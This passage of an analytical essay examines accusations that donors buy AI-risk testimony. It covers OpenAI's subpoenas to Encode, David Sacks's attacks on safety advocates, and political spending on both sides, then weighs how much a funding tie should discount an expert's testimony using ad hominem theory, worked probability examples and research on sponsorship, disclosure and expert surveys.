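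It is reasonable to ask about money from Musk because he owns a rival AI company. His funding would have created the same kind of conflict as Oracle's funding of research on Google.

But OpenAI had little evidence that Musk was paying. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected another group, CANI, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

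Michael Page, a former litigator who had once worked at OpenAI, argued that the requests went far beyond Musk. Encode's amicus brief already contained information about its funding, he wrote, and the attorney general of Delaware had filed a brief too without getting a subpoena. Three other nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had filed no brief at all. What they had in common with Encode was that they had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. (Page had collaborated with several of them, as he disclosed.)

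Kwon replied that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate them down. He also said that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but had not opposed it. But OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI from much of the law.

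Kwon's explanation is plausible for the requests about Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's private messages about a state bill to find out who funded Encode, since a list of donors would have been enough.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund was a better answer to O'Leary's question than Musk. Encode's website listed the fund among its supporters by October 2026, and the fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. At least one of Encode's backers therefore had a link to a competitor, which anyone could have found without a subpoena. The link is weak evidence about Encode's motives, because Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed.

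Encode refused to turn over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded. Kwon later wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025.

### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he began publicly attacking AI safety advocates. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to write rules that favor it. The accusation fits Clark awkwardly, since he had opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like picking winners.

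The following month, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, and that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest funder. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed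 its harms.

Weiss-Blatt's work and the grant records both support the claim that a few people fund much of this field. But the $1 billion is Weiss-Blatt's total for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, not a publicity budget, and a good deal of it pays for technical research that the public never sees.

The poll is worse evidence because China and the United States also differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else. The gap in opinion between them therefore can't show what one foundation's grants did. Sacks would have needed to compare American opinion before and after the grants, or with opinion in similar countries where Open Philanthropy spent very little.

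Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had bought public opinion, one would expect the public to repeat their concerns.

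There is better evidence that safety donors pay for publicity. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and other newsrooms. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner found that the 2025 fellows often wrote about safety and regulation, but it didn't compare them with other reporters who cover AI. Many of the fellows' stories were about present harms, such as deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

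Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said that the fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. But paying for 16 more AI reporters will produce more stories about AI's problems, even if every reporter is honest. One of those stories, published by NBC News, was about OpenAI's alleged use of legal tactics against critics such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds Tarbell. NBC News disclosed that tie in the article, whereas Fortune ran Fei-Fei Li's op-ed without a comparable disclosure.

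In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were also recruiting online content creators to warn about AI. That is a publicity campaign, although it began, or at least came to light, after Sacks made his accusation.

### Sacks's own investments

Reporters soon asked about Sacks's own investments. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The New York Times counted 449 in its investigation. Sacks's disclosures listed many of these companies as hardware or software businesses even though they marketed themselves as AI companies, according to SFist (2025).

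Sacks could work on AI policy despite these holdings because the White House had given him ethics waivers. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. She said they lacked the rigorous analysis needed to protect the public.

Sacks answered that he had sold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including those in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict of interest among his firm's investments. He hired a defamation law firm, which sent letters to the Times while the paper was still reporting the story, but the Times stood by its article.

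Sacks's sales were a real sacrifice, but a conflict of interest depends on what an official still owns. He helped shape the December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and fewer state laws could make many of his remaining investments more valuable. Dan Hendrycks gave up his shares in Gray Swan after helping to write a bill that never became law. By the same standard, Sacks should have sold his remaining AI investments or stayed out of work on the order.

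This doesn't show that Sacks favored the order because of his portfolio. He had long wanted light regulation, as had many people who own no start-ups. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accused him of steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry", but a policy can benefit industry without being corrupt, and supporters of this one think it benefits everyone else too.

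Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of the order, declined to use the funding argument against Sacks. "It's not he's got these conflicts," Bannon told NPR. "My bigger problem is his judgment." Bannon thought Sacks cared only about the industry's growth and had no plan for reducing the risks. Sacks could answer that criticism by producing a plan, but not by defending his investments.

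### The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism

The administration's attacks became much more frequent in September 2026. The Hugging Face breach had alarmed Congress over the summer, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning about AI. Scribner (2026) reported on 15 September, in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, that top administration figures had begun targeting effective altruism.

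The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media mid-month. Forlini also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, calling effective altruism's ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to strong-arm the military. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

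These remarks are funding accusations only in a loose sense. Hegseth and Michael were objecting mostly to effective altruists' beliefs and loyalty, and would presumably object just as much if the effective altruists were unpaid. But the Pentagon is also a customer of AI companies and research institutes, so an angry defense secretary could do more harm to RAND, for example, than a critical article could.

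It isn't obvious why the administration targeted this movement. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, noted that safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-wing of the tech right's opponents, and that populists who want to protect jobs should offend Sacks more. Leicht blamed a feud inside Silicon Valley and the safety advocates' own mistakes and hasty political alliances. Forlini's simpler explanation is that 70 percent of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left. Sacks's circle also had influence with the president. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, named the trend after the podcast Sacks co-hosts and called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley remarkably durable.

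The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. A Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began. A single poll can't establish a trend, and the breach and Coxon's resignation would probably have raised concern anyway. The attacks might have limited the increase. But anyone who believed donors had manufactured the public's fears would have expected exposing the donors to reduce those fears more.

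### Two investigations of the network

Two articles that autumn tried to supply the evidence. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published the first, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), on 21 September. The article describes a system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power.

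The foundation's best point is that investors in AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess those laboratories. Moskovitz has done both, which is a real conflict of interest. Much of the other evidence is about association. The foundation objects that the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's measurements are right. It also objects to METR working with RAND, because RAND gets over half of its money from the federal government. In 2023, critics had complained that RAND took money from Open Philanthropy. An institute that wanted to avoid both complaints would have trouble finding funders.

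The foundation was most concerned about people who had moved from fighting disinformation to working on AI policy. Its main example was Aviv Ovadya, who suggested in 2021 that Facebook could delay Donald Trump's posts by seven days instead of banning him. Ovadya later advised OpenAI on a program of ten $100,000 grants for public participation in AI rules. Readers who dislike the Facebook proposal may reasonably distrust Ovadya's judgment, but that disagreement is about free speech, and knowing who paid Ovadya wouldn't resolve it.

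The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further in October. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article focused on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, had helped organize the letter.

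Wang traced Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through their jobs and donations. Page Hedley had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed in 2022. Steven Adler had donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee funded mostly by the nonprofit Public First, which is funded mostly by Anthropic. Adler and Anthropic therefore supported the same committee, but this doesn't show that Anthropic paid Adler or had any part in the letter.

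The dates also make it hard to call the letter "premeditated." It came a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which Encode and Guidelight couldn't have planned. They may well have had a campaign ready for the next alarming incident, as advocacy groups do.

Wang also noted that Anthropic ranked among the top contributors to Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who both introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure. Companies can't legally give their own money to federal candidates, so these rankings count donations from employees and company-sponsored committees. Even so, the rankings are easier to check than a philosopher's old forum account, and it is fair to ask the two congressmen about them.

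The same reasoning would cast suspicion on the Stanford Review for its ties to Sacks. Peter Thiel, a longtime associate of Sacks, co-founded the newspaper, and Sacks worked on it as a student. That history doesn't prove that Sacks was involved in Wang's article, just as Hedley's old job doesn't prove that Bankman-Fried's money paid for the open letter.

### Political spending on both sides

While Sacks was accusing Open Philanthropy of buying public opinion, technology investors and AI companies were raising money to influence elections. Their super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million by the time of OpenAI's subpoenas, according to The Decoder. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future said it faced a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of regulation. Mowshowitz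 identifies a16z as a backer and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as its architect.

Leading the Future's $100 million isn't comparable to Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure, which includes years of grants for research and education. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which exists to help elect some politicians and defeat others. A member of Congress who angered it could lose an election, whereas ignoring a think tank's report would carry little risk.

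OpenAI, Google and a16z had also spent months lobbying for federal action against state AI laws, according to Michigan Public. Like Thierer, they objected to a patchwork of state rules, and they added that the patchwork would help China. Some of them would profit from federal action, but a committee can estimate the cost of complying with 50 different laws without knowing who raised the issue.

Supporters of regulation have political committees too, and Anthropic pays for much of their work. It is the main funder of Public First, the nonprofit behind the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic announced its support, though nonprofits of this type usually don't have to name their donors. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture has more substance than it had in 2025, because Anthropic is now paying to elect politicians who might write the rules for its industry. As with licensing, whether those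 rules would help Anthropic depends on what they require.

### Foreign money and data centers

In 2026 House Republicans made a separate accusation about opponents of data centers, most of whom have no connection to the experts who testify about AI risk. In a letter on 21 July, six members led by Lance Gooden of Texas asked the Justice Department to investigate whether groups with ties to China were secretly influencing the debate over data centers (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They cited reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute about a network of nonprofits around Neville Roy Singham, a tycoon based in China. They also cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations. OpenAI has its own interest in the debate because it needs new data centers.

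By then, nonprofit funding had itself become a subject of hearings. The members cited testimony about foreign influence in American nonprofits that Caitlin Sutherland of Americans for Public Trust gave to the House Ways and Means Committee in February 2026.

In September, Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar made a similar accusation about tax-exempt groups and urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). Covert funding from a foreign government would be serious, but it wouldn't settle whether residents are right about their electricity bills. This accusation is also different from the one against catastrophic-risk researchers. Nathaniel Moran signed Gooden's letter, and two days later he and Lieu introduced a bill to require an emergency shutdown switch for AI systems.

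### Disclosure requests, legal threats and silence

When a member of Congress asks a witness "who funds you?", the witness can answer in a sentence and the public learns something. Several accusers since 2024 have gone well beyond asking for disclosure.

| Accuser | What the accused faced | Could they simply decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, 2024 | A possible federal investigation | No, if prosecutors opened a case |
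| OpenAI, 2025 | A legal demand for donor lists and private messages | They could object, but needed lawyers to do it |
| Sacks and the Pentagon, 2025 and 2026 | Public criticism by officials | Yes |
| The Stanford Review and the Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026 | Public criticism | Yes |
| House Republicans on data centers, 2026 | Possible investigations by the Justice Department and tax authorities | No, if either opened a case |

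Legal demands burden their targets even when they fail. Page called OpenAI's subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism" because lawyers are expensive. OpenAI could easily pay for months of litigation, while Encode had three employees. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, found it "terrifying" to have a half-trillion-dollar company come after the group, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

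Neither of them stopped, however. Calvin kept quiet about SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but he said this was because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to overshadow the bill. Encode helped organize *Pacing the Frontier* the next summer. Johnston said the subpoena hadn't worked on him but might have if he had been "a bit more easily intimidated".

People who did fall silent would be much harder to find, since they would be unlikely to give interviews about it. Current and former OpenAI employees who had spoken to Encode in confidence had good reason to worry when the company asked for the messages. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas, beginning "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". If someone that senior saw a risk in speaking out, junior colleagues probably did too.

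The clearest evidence that money has kept AI experts quiet comes from an earlier episode at OpenAI. The company had presented departing employees with agreements not to criticize it, backed by threats to their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo exposed the practice, and both Achiam and Mowshowitz acknowledge that OpenAI moved quickly to correct it. Kokotajlo later gave the Senate his forecast about automated AI research. Under the old terms, a former employee could have lost a fortune for criticizing OpenAI in such testimony, and senators could not have learned from a disclosure form why someone else had declined to testify.

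## Whether a funding tie is a reason to discount testimony

Senators who learn who pays a witness can ignore the tie, trust the witness a little less, or treat the testimony as worthless. Most funding accusations name the donor without explaining why or how much the tie should reduce trust in the testimony, so the audience has to work that out.

In June 2023 Jason Matheny recommended licensing AI developers to the House Science Committee. The full argument for discounting his advice goes like this:

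1. Open Philanthropy, which funded Matheny's employer, RAND, wanted Congress to hear that advanced AI needs strict rules.
2. The money affected what Matheny said, or made it likelier that someone with his views would testify.
3. Committee members couldn't check for themselves whether licensing would make AI safer.
4. They should therefore have given his advice less weight than the same advice from someone without such a funder.

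### Where the argument can fail

Funders often want work on a subject more than they want a particular answer. Open Philanthropy worried in 2019 that regulation might come too early, and the donors to Brookings want conflicting things. An accuser therefore has to show which answer the funder wanted on the specific claim at issue. This isn't hard for testimony about licensing in 2023, because Open Philanthropy's spokesman publicly defended regulating the most advanced models. It would be much harder for testimony about how many AI chips China can make.

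The usual objection to the second step is that the witness held the view before receiving the money, as Stuart Russell and the founders of the R Street Institute did. This answers the charge that the money influenced the witness's view, but funding may still have affected who got to testify. That concern may be weaker for Matheny, because a committee chair might well invite the head of RAND regardless of who funds it.

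Members can often check more of a witness's testimony than the argument implies. Anyone could compare Fei-Fei Li's description of liability under SB 1047 with the text of the bill. When a witness gives reasons, the committee can examine them, and the witness's funding doesn't make them any worse. Forecasts are harder to check. Senators who heard Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast about automated AI research could look at the trends he cited but had to take much of the number on trust. It makes sense to discount forecasts more heavily than reasons, even when both come from the same witness.

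The conclusion also has a weakness, because it depends on comparing the witness with someone who has no interested funder, and many AI hearings include no such person. If every witness has a similar tie, discounting them all equally doesn't change their relative credibility.

### Ad hominem arguments

Logic textbooks call an attack on the speaker an ad hominem argument and usually list it among the fallacies. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* summarizes their account of the "circumstantial" version, in which the attacker alleges that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind the other person's position. A funding accusation fits this description. Hitchcock, however, denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy.

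The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), treats ad hominem arguments as reasonable but provisional. Each comes with a list of critical questions, and the argument no longer holds if the accuser can't answer one of them.

Walton's own circumstantial scheme is about inconsistency, which need not involve money. For example, a parent who smokes might tell a child not to. The child commits a fallacy by concluding that the parent's evidence about diseased lungs is therefore worthless. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, though the parent may be able to answer that doubt by explaining that nicotine is addictive.

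Some heads of AI companies warn about the technology they build. Dario Amodei, who runs one of these companies, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, according to a list of estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). It is reasonable to ask why he builds AI. He might say that less careful rivals would build it anyway. People will disagree about whether that justifies his work, but his estimate could be right even if it doesn't.

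Taking a grant, by contrast, doesn't contradict anything the witness says. A funding accusation is closer to what Walton calls a direct ad hominem, an attack on whether the speaker is trustworthy. He points out that lawyers do this properly all the time in cross-examination, because testimony depends on the witness's honesty. His questions need only slight changes to fit money:

- How good is the evidence for the tie?
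- Does the tie bear on the claim the witness is making?
- Does the argument depend on the witness's word, or can the audience check it?
- Is the accuser asking for less weight, or saying that the claim is false?

Several recent accusations fail one of these tests. OpenAI had almost no evidence for its suspicion about the "Tesla Place" house, and the complaint about open borders was irrelevant to METR's measurements. The objection to Li's undisclosed company is stronger, because the tie was real and bore on the bill, but it was only a reason to give her opinion less weight, not evidence that she was wrong about university research.

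### How much less weight?

A calculation with invented figures shows how a funding tie can affect the weight of testimony. Suppose a lawmaker thinks, before hearing any testimony, that there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of AI models will help amateurs make biological weapons.

An independent expert would assert the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. If 20 of 100 such claims are true, the expert would assert 16 of those and also 16 of the 80 false ones. Half of the 32 assertions would be true, so hearing the expert should raise the lawmaker's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 20 to 50 percent.

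Next suppose that a funder chose the expert and wants Congress to believe the claim. This expert would assert the claim 90 percent of the time if it is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. Out of the same 100 claims, the expert would assert 18 true ones and 48 false ones. Only 18 of those 66 are true, so the lawmaker's estimate should rise to about 27 percent.

Finally, suppose the funder picks only people who assert the claim. The lawmaker would then hear the claim whether or not it was true, so the testimony is not evidence for or against it, and the lawmaker's estimate stays at 20 percent.

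| Who asserts the claim | How often, if it is true | How often, if it is false | Lawmaker's estimate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Expert chosen by a funder who wants the claim believed | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Expert chosen only from people who assert it | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Expert chosen by a funder who wants the claim denied | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The estimate never falls below its starting point in any of these cases. A funding tie can make testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and a senator who becomes less worried about AI because a billionaire paid for the warning has made a mistake. The exception is a funder who pays for testimony mainly when the facts don't support the claim. If experts asserted the claim 60 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent when it was false, hearing it should lower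 the estimate to about 14 percent. An accuser who argues this needs evidence of the funder's habits as well as of the grant.

In the last row of the table, the expert asserts the claim even though their funder wanted it denied, and this testimony is as informative as the independent expert's.

The differences grow with more witnesses. If three independent experts whose errors are unrelated all assert the claim, the lawmaker's estimate should rise to 94 percent. It should stay at 20 percent if a funder picked the three because they assert the claim, however distinguished they are. A senator who heard from RAND and CSET in September 2023 was probably somewhere between these two cases.

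The value of the testimony depends almost entirely on how often the funder's expert would assert the claim if it were false. If that rate is 60 percent, the testimony is nearly useless, but if it is 30 percent, the testimony raises the estimated probability that the claim is true to 43 percent, not far short of the estimate after an independent expert's testimony.

### What research on industry sponsorship found

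The best evidence on how much sponsors sway results comes from medicine, where most clinical trial reports declare who paid. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that they combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and that their results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

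The 2012 edition pooled 48 studies. It found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as independent research to report a positive outcome (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials favored a treatment, about 66 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

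The sponsored trials did not look worse on other measures of quality, such as the risk of bias in their design. One possible explanation is that their conclusions went further than the data. Another is that sponsors choose easy comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be careful and honest without revealing that a competitor's drug works better. Some of the gap may also be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

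The link between funding and results varies a lot by field. Of 11 earlier studies of surgical research, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six didn't. The link is much stronger in research on drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer funded the work. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavorable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

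As a rough illustration, suppose sponsorship made the independent expert in the example 1.32 times as likely to assert a false claim, and changed nothing else. The lawmaker's estimate would rise to 43 percent instead of 50, which is a modest discount. Testimony probably deserves a larger discount than drug trials do, because a trial has a protocol and a regulator may look at the data, while a witness can choose which facts to mention.

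In the AI debate, the closest match to a drug company is an AI company or a trade association that represents many of them. A foundation has no product whose sales depend on what its grantees conclude, so the 1.32 figure can't be applied to a grant from Open Philanthropy or MacArthur. The studies of company money in AI research don't provide a substitute, because they counted ties and citations and did not compare conclusions.

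But foundations have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy and its staff would look foolish if AI risk turned out to be imaginary, and its main donors have a stake in Anthropic. The foundations that fund the present-harms groups face a similar risk to their reputations.

The finding from other fields that applies best here is that funders influence which questions researchers study. In a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40 percent concentrated on lack of exercise and 10 percent on highly processed food. That imbalance can lead readers to think more about exercise even if nobody falsifies anything. Philanthropies also choose which questions to fund, so the number of reports on biological weapons or biased algorithms is weak evidence of which problem is worse.

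### What happens when advisers disclose

Lawmakers can discount testimony for a funding tie only if they know about the tie, which is the idea behind the House disclosure form. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, but their own experiments give reasons to expect less from it.

In the best-known experiments, volunteers guessed the value of things such as jars of coins with the help of an adviser. The adviser earned more when the volunteer guessed too high, and in some versions had to disclose this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that volunteers generally discounted biased advice too little even after the disclosure, and that disclosing could make the advice more biased.

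*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two proposed reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who have warned their audience may feel free to put their own interests first, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount what they say. As an invented example, suppose a volunteer is guessing the value of a jar of coins that holds $15, and the adviser gains from a high guess. Without disclosure, the adviser says $20 and the volunteer subtracts $2, guessing $18. With disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the volunteer, now more suspicious, subtracts $4, but the resulting guess of $20 is further from the true value.

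Later experiments found that people may trust an adviser less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker 2020) reports that this pressure weakens when people can decide out of the adviser's sight. Patients may well feel it with a doctor, but it is probably small at a hearing, because members of Congress insult witnesses fairly often and vote weeks or months later.

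Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, it reduced bias when the audience got feedback on past advice and advisers had reputations to protect. Church and Kuang found that it worked when the audience could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when advisers had a strong professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made advisers' lies unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for instance, knew the true value within a narrow range, and the audience could later see that many of them had given figures outside it. Real advisers usually have a defensible answer that also pays well.

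In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who cared about their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

AI hearings have some of the conditions that help disclosure work. Committees usually hear opposing witnesses, and many witnesses return and want to be believed the next time. But hearings lack quick feedback. A volunteer in an experiment learns what was in the jar a few minutes later, while a senator may wait decades to learn whether a warning about extinction was exaggerated. For such claims, hearings seem more like the experiments in which disclosure failed.

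The experiments also leave out reporters, rival witnesses and committee staff, who make the most use of disclosures. They read the forms and grant pages, and they have the time and motive to check a claim once they know about a tie. Politico's investigation of Open Philanthropy is an example. So disclosure may be worth having even if the members who hear the testimony adjust for it badly, though a completed form shouldn't reassure anyone about the witness.

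### Asking researchers whom no donor picked

Selection is the harder problem, because even an honest witness may be unrepresentative. The remedy is to ask a larger group that the funder didn't choose. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers to the 2023 survey from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues.

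Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, 1,321 people gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The year before, the median researcher had also put 5 percent on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

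These people get their money from many sources, including governments, companies and nonprofits, so it is hard to believe that Open Philanthropy bought their opinion. But 5 percent is far below the estimates some of the best-known witnesses give. Dan Hendrycks has given a figure above 80 percent. A committee that heard only from him, or only from people who put the risk near zero, would get a misleading idea of opinion in the field.

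Critics have made a funding accusation against the survey too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed out that Open Philanthropy had partly funded AI Impacts. By Walton's questions, the tie is real and relevant, since the funder cares about the answer. But the survey went to people who had published in leading venues, so the organizers couldn't handpick them. Worried people might still have been more likely to respond, so Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups responded more than others. The organizers could also have slanted the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because he thought the survey invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would happen. His criticism is stronger than the funding one, since anyone can read the questions and decide whether he is right.

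The wording of a survey question seems to matter a great deal. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Bias and privacy, two of the main concerns of present-harms researchers, got 4.5 and 4 percent, only slightly more than existential risk.

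The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put a 5 percent chance on catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Each camp can therefore accurately quote the survey it prefers. Karanam also reports that the share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. If employers' money strongly shaped this opinion, one would expect the shares to differ.

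Selection can also happen without money. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. Nobody had paid the attendees to hold this view, and they had come because the subject interested them. Experts who choose to specialize in AI safety probably differ from their colleagues for much the same reason.

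*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a related pattern among AI experts, in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The evidence may persuade people who study it, or it may be that only worried people study it. The survey doesn't show which is right, but either would explain the disagreement between experts without donor influence.

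Newer surveys suggest that concern has spread. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median answer for the period to 2100 of 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Witnesses who ask for that are no longer far from the middle of their field, regardless of who funds them.

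### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton's warnings are the hardest to explain by funding. He resigned from Google to speak freely about AI's risks, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He had a financial interest in staying quiet, and any Google shares he kept would give him a reason to oppose strict rules. He still has non-financial interests, since issuing warnings brings a famous scientist a lot of attention, but he already had plenty of attention.

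Hinton may still be wrong, and published lists variously give his estimate of the risk as 10 to 20 percent and as 50 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 0.01 percent, at least a thousand times lower. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and Meta had an obvious interest in light regulation. Anyone who discounts a RAND witness because of Open Philanthropy funding should also discount LeCun's statements from that period. The same defense applies to him too, since he argued openly from his own technical views, which anyone could examine.

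Bengio's case is less clear-cut. He puts the risk of catastrophe at about 20 percent. His nonprofit, LawZero, launched in 2025, so donations to it can't have influenced his 2023 Senate testimony. But one of its donors, Open Philanthropy, had awarded $2.4 million in 2017 for AI safety research in Montreal, most of it to Bengio and his co-investigators. He became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, which is a long delay if the grant was meant to buy his opinion. The grant may have encouraged him to think about the subject, but that is a normal purpose of research funding.

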